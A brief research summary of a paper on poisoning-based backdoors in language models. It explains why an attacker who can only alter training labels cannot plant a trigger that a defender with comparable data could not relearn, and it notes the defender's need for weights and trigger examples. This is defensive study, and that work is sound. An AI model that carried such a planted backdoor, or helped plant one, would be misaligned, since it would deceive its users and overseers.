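*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.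 But the defender needs access to the model's weights as well as examples of the trigger, and someone who doesn't know that a backdoor exists is unlikely to have such examples.
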